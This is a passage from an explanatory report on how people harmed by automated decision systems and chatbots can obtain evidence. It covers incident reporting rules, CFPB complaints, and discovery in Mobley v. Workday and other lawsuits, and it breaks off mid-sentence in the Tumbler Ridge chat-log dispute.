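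The EU AI Act does not require anyone to tell a victim that an incident report exists. Under Article 85, she can complain to the authority that receives these reports, and it must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision. If nobody died or fell ill, a case of discrimination counts as an incident only if the law was breached, and the company that may have caused the incident judges whether it was.

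Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reports requested in a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice would cover the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that contributed. Such a report would be among the most useful documents a claimant could have, but it goes only to the authorities.

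California's frontier AI law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Members of the public can also file reports. But like the law's other duties, the reporting duty mainly covers catastrophes, along with stolen models and loss of control.

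The public can't get the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and even the versions that lawmakers see may have trade secrets removed. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly anonymised summary, but a victim could read it without recognising her own case. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, gives large developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its reports also pass only between companies and the state.

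### A complaint that the company must answer

The CFPB, the American consumer finance agency, takes complaints directly from the people harmed. A person describes her problem online and the agency forwards it to the company, usually within a day. The company then has 15 days to answer her and the agency, or 60 if it first explains the delay. It must also classify the outcome as money, some other relief or an explanation only. Marta could file a complaint if a credit bureau refused to delete the other woman's debt.

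Companies answered 99.6 percent of complaints on time in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Their answers varied a great deal by product:

| Subject of complaint | Money | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | Under 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit cards | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Bank accounts | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Debt collection | Under 1% | 23% | 66% |
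| Mortgages | 2% | 3% | 91% |
| All complaints | Under 1% | 37% | 53% |

Most of the rest got an administrative reply, for example because the company suspected fraud. Companies reported paying a total of $104.8 million, which the agency has not verified. Complaints more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the money rose by only 12 percent, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026). Credit reports account for nearly all the growth in complaints, and people who complain about them usually want a correction, so the small rise in payments is less damning than it looks. A 40 percent correction rate is good compared with anything else in this field.

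#### When nobody enforces the duty

The credit bureaus differed widely in how often they resolved complaints in the consumer's favour. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian did so for nearly 20 percent of complaints in 2024 and under 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax showed no similar decline, and it was the only one of the three under a new consent order, a binding settlement with the CFPB that required it to fix how it handled disputes. When a Texan asked all three to remove the same fraudulent account, only Equifax gave relief.

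The timing of the drop in Experian's relief rate fits the view that companies correct errors when they fear a regulator, since the new administration had begun to dismantle the CFPB in February 2025. The drop may also have other causes. The bureaus say that credit-repair firms file many illegitimate complaints, and TransUnion says it now sends some third-party complaints to a different internal channel. The CFPB adds that companies applied different definitions of relief, and that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million. Different definitions could explain why Experian's rate is lower than Equifax's, but they are less likely to explain such a steep drop at Experian in one year unless it also changed its definition.

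A duty to reply also doesn't ensure a good reply. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She complained through the CFPB and included documents proving the loan was his. All three credit bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers, and she sued them in January 2026.

By late 2026 the agency behind the system was much weaker. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the agency's staff had shrunk by almost 40 percent since January 2025. The agency had dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases and started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. It has still mostly kept forwarding complaints to companies. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce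 and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) describes a failure in February 2025, when complaints did not reach companies for more than two weeks and staff under a stop-work order did not notice. In June 2026 about 17,100 complaints were waiting for someone to route them by hand, a tiny share of the millions that arrive each year.

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing people's written accounts of their problems, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). The public has lost more from this than complainants have. The CFPB argued that the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unfair to companies' reputations. It has moved the old ones to an online reading room and still shares complaints with other regulators. NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* objects that the public needs this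 information to hold companies accountable. The agency is right that a complaint proves nothing by itself, but the same is true of most of what starts an investigation.

### What a record adds to a claim

Suppose hiring software had a complaint system like the CFPB's. In January 2028, an applicant named Daniel complains that a hiring program read his twelve years of payroll work as one year. The provider replies that it sees no error. In March, the same version of the program rejects Marta.

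Daniel's complaint would make a fault in the program a more likely explanation than a mistake in her own CV, particularly if twenty other people had described the same problem. Like the error rates in a model card, it would show that the provider knew of the problem before it affected her. Her lawyer would also learn from it that others might join a claim too small for one person to bring, but would still have to find them because published complaints leave out names.

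A news-based database is weaker evidence on each point. An American court will generally not accept a newspaper story as proof that the events in it happened. The court may accept the story as proof that the company had notice, but then Marta must show that somebody at the company saw it. A provider's answer to a complaint shows that somebody there saw the complaint. With either record, she would also have to show that the earlier incidents were similar enough to hers, and neither could replace the deleted log that would have shown what the program did with her CV.

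Complaint records can also prompt action that no single complainant could. In February 2022, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that they had braked for no reason. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) describes repeatedly using the accounts the CFPB publishes to find larger trends for his reporting at ProPublica. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* quotes letters in which four senators cited the figures on falling relief to Experian and TransUnion. Those figures existed only because the CFPB publishes how each company closed each complaint.

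### Would publicity make companies less candid?

The main objection to publishing incidents is that companies will report fewer of them, or describe them so vaguely that nobody learns anything. The standard example is aviation, where American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish people and generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Without that protection, many pilots would probably keep quiet.

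Evidence from finance gives some support to the worry about vagueness. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to disclose those risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures predicted later breaches less well. But Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

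However, the aviation scheme is a poor model for withholding information from people harmed by AI. It protects individuals who report their own errors, and it excludes accidents, which a separate agency investigates and reports on publicly. California's law, by contrast, makes a company's report confidential even when people have been hurt.

English hospitals must send incident reports to a national system for learning. Since 2014, a "duty of candour" has also required them to tell a patient who suffers serious harm in an incident what they know about it, and to apologise. The apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. Hospitals have followed the duty unevenly, but it separates the analysis, which may need to be confidential, from the basic facts that the injured person needs.

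An equivalent for AI could leave the provider's root-cause report with the regulator. It could also require a short message to everyone the fault may have affected, giving the name of the system, the date of the decision, the nature of the fault and where to complain. If the provider of Marta's software had discovered the misread dates in April 2028 and the employer had written to applicants in May, she could have asked for her log four months before the employer was free to delete it.

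## Evidence obtained through courts

Someone who never receives such a message can still sue and ask a judge to make the company hand over its records. In the stage of a lawsuit that American lawyers call discovery, each side can demand documents, data and sworn answers from the other, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. Plaintiffs obtained Idaho's care formula and Fujitsu's records of Horizon's faults through lawsuits, after the defendants had resisted releasing them.

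### What an American claimant can demand

Under the US federal rules, a claimant can ask for anything relevant to her claim, as long as the work of producing it is proportionate to what is at stake. If Marta's letting agent had turned her down in Boston, she could have sued and asked for the two figures she lacked, the agent's cut-off and the weight given to a rent debt.

A party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Control generally means a legal right to get something on demand, so a landlord who keeps old files with a storage firm controls them. If the evidence belongs to someone outside the lawsuit, the claimant has to send that person or company a subpoena, a separate legal demand that the recipient can contest.

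Attorney-client privilege lets people withhold communications made for legal advice from the other side, however relevant they are. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell their company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. An engineer's memo to the lawyers about faulty brakes stays secret, but the engineer still has to answer truthfully if the other side asks whether the brakes were faulty.

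Trade secrets get weaker protection. A judge can make a company disclose a formula under a protective order that limits who may see it, often to the other side's lawyers and experts. Marta's expert could then test the formula, though Marta might never see it herself.

Discovery seldom gets far until a judge decides that the complaint describes a plausible legal wrong. A claimant therefore needs some evidence before she can demand the rest, so even a weak early disclosure, such as a figure in a system card, is useful to her lawyers.

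### Derek Mobley's claim

Workday is a Californian company whose software other companies use to recruit staff. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 without getting any. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, arguing that its screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability.

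Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He had not identified a specific practice that caused a disparity, or shown why employment law should apply to a software supplier. In July 2024 she let the disparate impact claim in his amended complaint go ahead, because he alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools, which could make Workday liable as their agent. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

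Mobley knew how many times he had been rejected and when, but he had no score or log. Some rejection emails came outside business hours and within an hour of his applying. Judge Lin found that the number and timing of the rejections, with his allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

A run of rejections is fairly weak evidence of discrimination. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or offers for about 7.6 percent of applications, according to figures the plaintiffs cite in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application had the same independent chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. But for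 someone with a 2 percent chance each time, it would be 13 percent, and a weak CV lowers a person's chances with every employer. The rejections were a good reason to look at the data, which the plaintiffs have spent most of the time since trying to get.

### The collective

American age-discrimination law lets workers sue together as a "collective", which each person has to choose to join. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed one to form in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). At this stage the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations that a single policy affected all of them, and the only consequence was that others would be told about the case. After the evidence has been gathered, the company can ask the judge to break up the group. If the judge agrees, each person must sue alone.

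The order describes a Workday feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job advert and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it cannot score the application. Employers can turn the feature on or off. To belong to the collective, a person must have been at least 40, must have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, and must meet three further conditions:

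- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Judge Lin said that someone with a "low" score could qualify, and told the parties to work out whether someone with a "fair" or "good" score could too. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. She rejected the idea that a company could avoid notice because its alleged discrimination was so widespread.

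At the hearing, Workday admitted that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up the score that Candidate Skills Match had given a particular applicant. Workday therefore had records that could show many applicants whether the software had scored them.

In July 2025 Judge Lin expanded the collective to include people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought in 2024. In December the court approved a plan for notifying potential members. A press release carried by the radio station KCCR invited anyone who had applied through Workday since September 2020, at age 40 or older, to join by 7 March 2026. Applicants could not learn from the release whether the AI had scored them, so people signed up without knowing whether they met the collective's definition.

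### What the court let them see

In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to produce its bias tests, its customers' data on applicants, and the reports it files on its own workforce. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles such disputes for Judge Lin, ruled on 29 May.

The judge held that privilege protected Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, quote her reasons: Workday had said that its lawyers "curated the data", that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had sent nothing to a regulator. The plaintiffs cited *Upjohn* to argue that test data and computer code are facts, which privilege does not protect. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by the defence firm Houston Harbaugh, the ruling instead followed an older Georgia case. In that case the raw data behind a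 statistical analysis was not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it could be, because they reveal how the lawyer thinks.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and showing some 2023 test data to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests exist. A few weeks later, Workday was still telling reporters that "we rigorously test our products", according to Claims Journal. Keeping the tests privileged does limit Workday's defense, because it would probably have to produce them if it argued at trial that they had found no bias.

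The ruling on the applicants' data depended on Workday's customer agreement, which says that the employer owns the data Workday stores. Workday may disclose the data when the law requires, and the employer can go to court to stop that. Favro, in *AI Governance*, explains that Workday therefore had no legal right to get the data on demand, and so no control over it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that employers may still have to produce the data under a subpoena. Workday had itself suggested subpoenas, according to a Bloomberg Law article excerpted in Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But some of the organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

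The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's workforce reports. Large American employers file the EEO-1, which counts their staff by job category, race and sex, and federal contractors have had to prepare further records. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so these documents could help show whether it knew of possible disparities. The EEO-1 is a poor substitute for the data the plaintiffs requested, since it counts Workday's employees, not the people it rejected, and does not record age.

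| What the plaintiffs wanted | Who has it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A list of Workday's customers | Workday | Workday produced it in October 2025 |
| Bias tests, with their data and code | Workday and its lawyers | Privileged |
| Applicants' data and scores | Workday stores them for the employers | Not in Workday's control; the plaintiffs must ask each employer |
| Workday's own workforce reports | Workday | Workday must produce them |

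Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling on 24 June, two days after giving the plaintiffs a larger win. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not protect people who live elsewhere and apply for jobs elsewhere. She called that position "odd" at the hearing, Law360 reported, and ruled that the law covers what Workday allegedly does from its Californian headquarters, wherever the applicant lives. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday answers for its own conduct under that law, so its liability does not depend on an employer's. She also allowed a disability claim to proceed over software that detects signs of illness, such as medical leave, in an applicant's history. She struck out a claim for Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was itself liable as an employer, because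 the plaintiffs had not had permission to add them.

### "There is no evidence"

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the collective's members. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

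Workday's own objections helped create some of the gaps in evidence that it benefited from. In 2025 it said it could look up scores with its customers' consent. In 2026 it successfully resisted producing customers' data, then relied on the lack of proof that anyone had a score. Judge Lin had also suggested using graduation years in place of missing ages, but those are also in the employers' data.

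Workday has a better argument, however. The people who joined the case describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not, so a rejection does not show that the software was involved. The same figures suggest that many of them did encounter it somewhere. If about 18 percent of employers had a feature on, and people applied without regard to that, someone who applied to ten employers had an 87 percent chance of applying to at least one that had a feature on (1 − 0.82¹⁰, calculated from the unrounded share). An employer may have used the feature for only some jobs, which would lower the chance of encountering it. In any case, this probability does not identify which of a person's applications the AI scored. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

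### What a record of each score would have changed

If every rejection had come with one line giving the employer, the date, the feature used, its result, and whether a person opened the application, applicants could tell whether they belong in the collective. Denise, a hypothetical 52-year-old who was rejected for 40 jobs, would learn that the software scored eight of her applications: five "low", two "fair" and one "strong". The five low scores would place her in the collective, and whether the two fair scores count would depend on where the judge draws the line. The 32 rejections without a score would give her no claim against Workday.

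Workday could not then claim there is no evidence that it scored her. The plaintiffs would also have known from the start which employers to subpoena. Such a line should be easy to produce, since Workday has the score and can see which features are on.

The lines would not prove discrimination. Everyone in the collective is over 40, so even 15,000 complete records would contain no younger applicants to compare them with. If 45 percent of the collective's scores were "low", the applicants would still need the employers' data to compare that with the figure for people in their twenties. Denise's record also would not show that a recruiter would have hired her. Judge Lin has said that applicants who intend to apply again can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified, but that their qualifications could affect a claim for money.

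### Mary Louis and her score

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black security guard, applied for a flat near Boston. She had a housing voucher, with which the government pays much of the rent, and a good reference from her landlord of many years. The management company used a screening product from SafeRent Solutions, whose report gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her. The company told her it could not override the result.

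She, another tenant and a local charity sued in 2022 in *Louis v. SafeRent*. They argued that the score relied on credit history and did not account for the voucher, although a voucher makes unpaid rent much less likely. Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to use vouchers and have lower credit scores on average, so the practice harmed them most. In July 2023 the judge let the disparate impact claim against SafeRent proceed under the Fair Housing Act, although the plaintiffs didn't know the score's formula.

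SafeRent settled without admitting fault, and a judge approved the terms in November 2024. It agreed to pay about $2.3 million, roughly half of it to the lawyers. For five years, it will not score applicants with vouchers anywhere in the country unless an independent organisation has validated the score. The settlement came too late for Louis to get the flat. The public never saw the formula, but Louis did not need it, because the wrong lay in what the score left out, and she could see that from the report and her own circumstances.

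### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The claimants suing UnitedHealth have seen much more of the company's documents but have won much less. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His UnitedHealth plan stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days, and his family paid more than $12,000 a month until he died the next year. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth let a program override doctors. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care. The company says it is only a guide and that medical staff make the decisions.

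The complaint alleges that the program is wrong 90 percent of the time, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. That figure can't be generalized to all denials, since the complaint also says only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 200 of 100,000 patients appeal and 180 win, nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 would have won. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

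In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He kept the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, since its own plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. To prove this claim, the claimants needed evidence that a program had made the decisions instead, but not that the program was biased or inaccurate. UnitedHealth tried to limit the first round of discovery and lost, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce a wide range of internal documents about the program. By then the case had run for more than two years without a ruling on whether the company broke its contracts, and no patient had received money from it.

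Louis had proof that the software had scored her and an obvious flaw to complain about. Under the UnitedHealth patients' contract, who made the decision is a legal question. Mobley's collective started with none of these advantages, which probably explains much of its difficulty.

### Should bias tests stay private?

Companies have a serious argument for keeping their tests private. A firm that must give every bad result to the next claimant has a reason not to test. If its lawyers can run the tests in confidence, it will test more, find problems sooner and fix them, which will also help applicants it never hears from. The New York employers that withheld their bias audits give some support to the claim that mandatory disclosure discourages testing.

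The Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university had refused to give the federal agency its confidential reviews of a professor who alleged discrimination, saying that reviewers would stop being candid. The justices unanimously ordered disclosure and doubted that reviewers would become less candid. American courts have also been reluctant to recognise a general privilege for a company's criticism of itself. The Workday ruling applies an established privilege, but it gives much the same protection to a company that puts lawyers in charge of its tests. The law firm Houston Harbaugh calls the ruling a "roadmap". It advises companies to have lawyers choose the data and define the method, to keep those tests apart from any done for regulators, and never to cite the results in their defence.

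Nobody seems to have measured whether firms test more when the results stay secret, or whether they fix what they find. A company whose lawyers know about a disparity has a legal reason to fix it, but it has less to fear from leaving it alone if claimants will never see the test. The stronger defense of privilege is that protecting the company's own analysis does limited harm if claimants can do theirs. Claimants could get the raw data in the Georgia case. In *Mobley*, the contracts put the raw data out of reach too, and claimants are harmed when they can get neither the analysis nor the data. A court could keep the lawyers' tests privileged and let the plaintiffs' expert run matched CVs through the software under a protective order.

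Employers can weaken their own defense by destroying the data or never keeping it. CDF Labor Law warns that a plaintiff or an agency may be allowed to infer adverse impact if an employer failed to keep the figures. The federal guidelines behind that inference cover race and sex but not age, so they would not help Mobley's collective.

### Courts in Europe

Most courts in continental Europe have nothing like American discovery. A claimant usually has to bring her own evidence. A judge may order the other side to produce a particular document that she can identify, but she cannot ask for every email about bias testing. England is closer to the American model, since each side may have to disclose documents that damage its own case.

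European discrimination law partly makes up for this through its rules on the burden of proof. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish employer with an opaque pay system paid men more than women on average. The Court of Justice held that, in such a case, a woman need only show the difference in averages, and the employer must then prove that the system doesn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer in Germany was twice refused a job without an interview and asked who had got it. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a judge could treat the employer's complete refusal to disclose any as one sign of discrimination. Neither case involved software, but a lawyer could use both against an employer that won't explain a score.

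#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 goes further, but for a narrower set of harms. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer must pay for damage that a defect causes even if nobody was negligent. Free open-source software that is not part of a business is exempt.

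The directive still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

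Suppose an app on sale from January 2027 tells a diabetic man to take ten times his usual dose of insulin, and he ends up in hospital. The company refuses to produce the app's record of the advice. The court presumes that the app was defective, and an overdose is the harm one would expect from such a defect, so the company would have to prove that something else caused the overdose. In American courts, a judge can also treat a fact as established when a party refuses to disclose evidence, but the judge can choose not to impose this penalty, so the claimant can't count on it.

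The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It leaves out purely financial losses, and its preamble says that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves count. Marta therefore could not use it for the flat, the loan or the payroll job, and neither could anyone else refused credit, work or benefits, however badly the software failed. The directive also covers only manufacturers and others who supply the product, so people cannot use it against an employer or agency that merely uses a bad system.

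#### The directive that would have covered them

The European Commission had planned a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence about those systems, and presume a breach of duty if they did not comply. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The directive would have covered fault-based claims under national law, and the Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example.

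In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had said that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. That is partly true for injuries, but not for refused jobs and loans, because the Product Liability Directive excludes them.

The remaining rules depend on each country. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 to replace the country's 1989 act. If a state misses the deadline, claimants cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Italy's AI law of September 2025 begins to address the gap left by the withdrawn proposal by directing the government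 to draft rules on compensation for harm from AI, including who bears the burden of proof.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information laws let people harmed by a public body request documents without suing. Anyone can make a request, usually without giving a reason, and the authority must answer within a fixed time, such as 20 working days in Britain. Requests can cover rules, contracts, tests and correspondence, which a person does not get by asking for her own data.

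In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used a public records request to get the code of two older versions of the model that the family benefits agency uses to choose whom to investigate. The group's analysis, published in 2023, found that a low income or unemployment raised a person's risk score. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using the model. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, got the welfare department's fairness analysis of a model that flags claims for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit. The analysis, which became public in December 2024, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

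Both requests produced group-level evidence that a claimant would struggle to get from a private company. They did not show any individual why a model had flagged her, and neither led directly to a payment. Authorities can also refuse requests, usually citing fraud prevention, suppliers' trade secrets or legal advice. They cited legal advice to keep Robodebt's internal warnings from the public. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold a supplier's business information by no longer requiring them to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Still, a request costs little, and a lawyer can at least learn from a refusal what to ask a judge for.

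### Cost, delay and secret settlements

Filing the Workday case cost $402. Discovery costs far more, and the plaintiffs' lawyers struggled with it. In January 2026, a week before they were due to ask for class status, they requested six more months. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received the customer list in October but had sent no subpoenas, and they appeared to have left whole volumes of documents undownloaded for months. She asked whether they intended to invest what the case required or bring in other lawyers. Workday was also partly to blame, since it was still producing documents and had only just supplied its list of privileged ones.

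If a rejected applicant might win $5,000 and an expert costs $30,000, suing alone makes no sense, even with perfect evidence, unless a law makes the loser pay. If Workday's motion succeeds, more than 15,000 people will have to sue separately, and most presumably won't. At the hearing in March 2027, four years into the case, the court will be deciding who may sue together, not whether the software discriminates.

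Most lawsuits settle, and a private settlement can keep what discovery found from the public. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled on secret terms with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in 2018 when his car hit a highway barrier with Autopilot on. A protective order can have a similar effect, because lawyers who have seen a company's files under one usually can't use them for their next client, who has to seek the evidence again.

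A company will often pay more to keep a case quiet, and a family with medical bills has no duty to turn down that money so that others can see the evidence. Class settlements are different because a judge has to approve them in public, so anyone can read what SafeRent promised in its settlement. Florida goes further and bars its courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard", but a judge would have to stretch that phrase to cover a score that deprives people of jobs.

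## Conversation records from general-purpose chatbots

Secrecy is a particular problem in lawsuits over chatbots, because the main evidence is usually a private conversation on the company's servers. When a bank decides to refuse a loan, the applicant can ask which rule it applied to which data. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini make no such decision about their users. They write replies, and the harm comes from what a person does after reading one. A list of principal reasons or a counterfactual would explain nothing, since the person did not apply for anything and had no threshold to meet.

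A provider can publish how often a CV reader gets dates wrong, but a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT has no fixed task, so its provider can't publish an error rate for everything people ask it. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk uses, which normally don't include a chat about a sore leg.

The remaining evidence is the conversation itself, which is better evidence than most people in the earlier cases had. It contains the program's exact words, usually with the time of each message, but not everyone who needs the record can get it.

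### Who can get the conversation

Users have the easiest access to their own chat records. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He could presumably read the advice again in his account. Users can also export their chats, and in the EU they can demand a copy under the GDPR. Users lose chats mainly by deleting them, because OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its servers within 30 days.

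Adam Raine's parents could search his devices, but other families may be unable to unlock a dead user's phone. Under a model law that most American states have adopted, an executor can get the contents of a dead person's electronic communications only if the person agreed to this or a court orders it, but can get most other digital property by default. A family could therefore have to go to court if a chat with a program counts as a communication. German families have a stronger position. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made Facebook open a 15-year-old girl's account to her parents, who wanted to know whether her death under a train had been suicide. The court reasoned that her contract with Facebook had passed to her heirs, and the same reasoning ought to cover a chatbot account.

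People hurt by a chatbot's user have the weakest access to the user's conversation records. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate says ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. According to Fortune (2025), the estate says OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history, so it had to rely on public chats. Those chats include no specific conversation about killing her or himself. The estate had to sue without knowing whether the rest of the history contained one or would help OpenAI.

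A living user can be an even bigger obstacle, since he has no reason to help. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm behind many of these suits, also represents a woman who alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to fabricate psychological reports about her and harass her with them. She needs his conversations, which he is very unlikely to hand over.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had named her (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT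 account*, 2026).

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco in April. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province and the school district have also sued, and by November there were 41 suits. The families want money and a court order against the company (NBC Palm Springs, 2026).

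The complaints' central claim is that OpenAI should have warned the police. They allege that the staff who reviewed the account in June 2025 judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but management overruled them. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. The September complaints also allege that the officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, made the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

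The conversations cannot settle this dispute because they show what the reviewers could have read, but not what the reviewers recommended or who rejected their recommendations. The claimants need the safety flag, the reviewers' notes and the messages between staff and managers to find that out.

#### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI gave police the second account soon after the shooting. But it refused the province's request for the conversations, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked a court there to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

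By autumn the families' lawyers evidently had the logs, since they were proposing redactions. The California court had to decide whether the public could read them too. American courts presume that it can, and a party that wants secrecy has to give specific and compelling reasons. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three on 3 December 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives her reasons:

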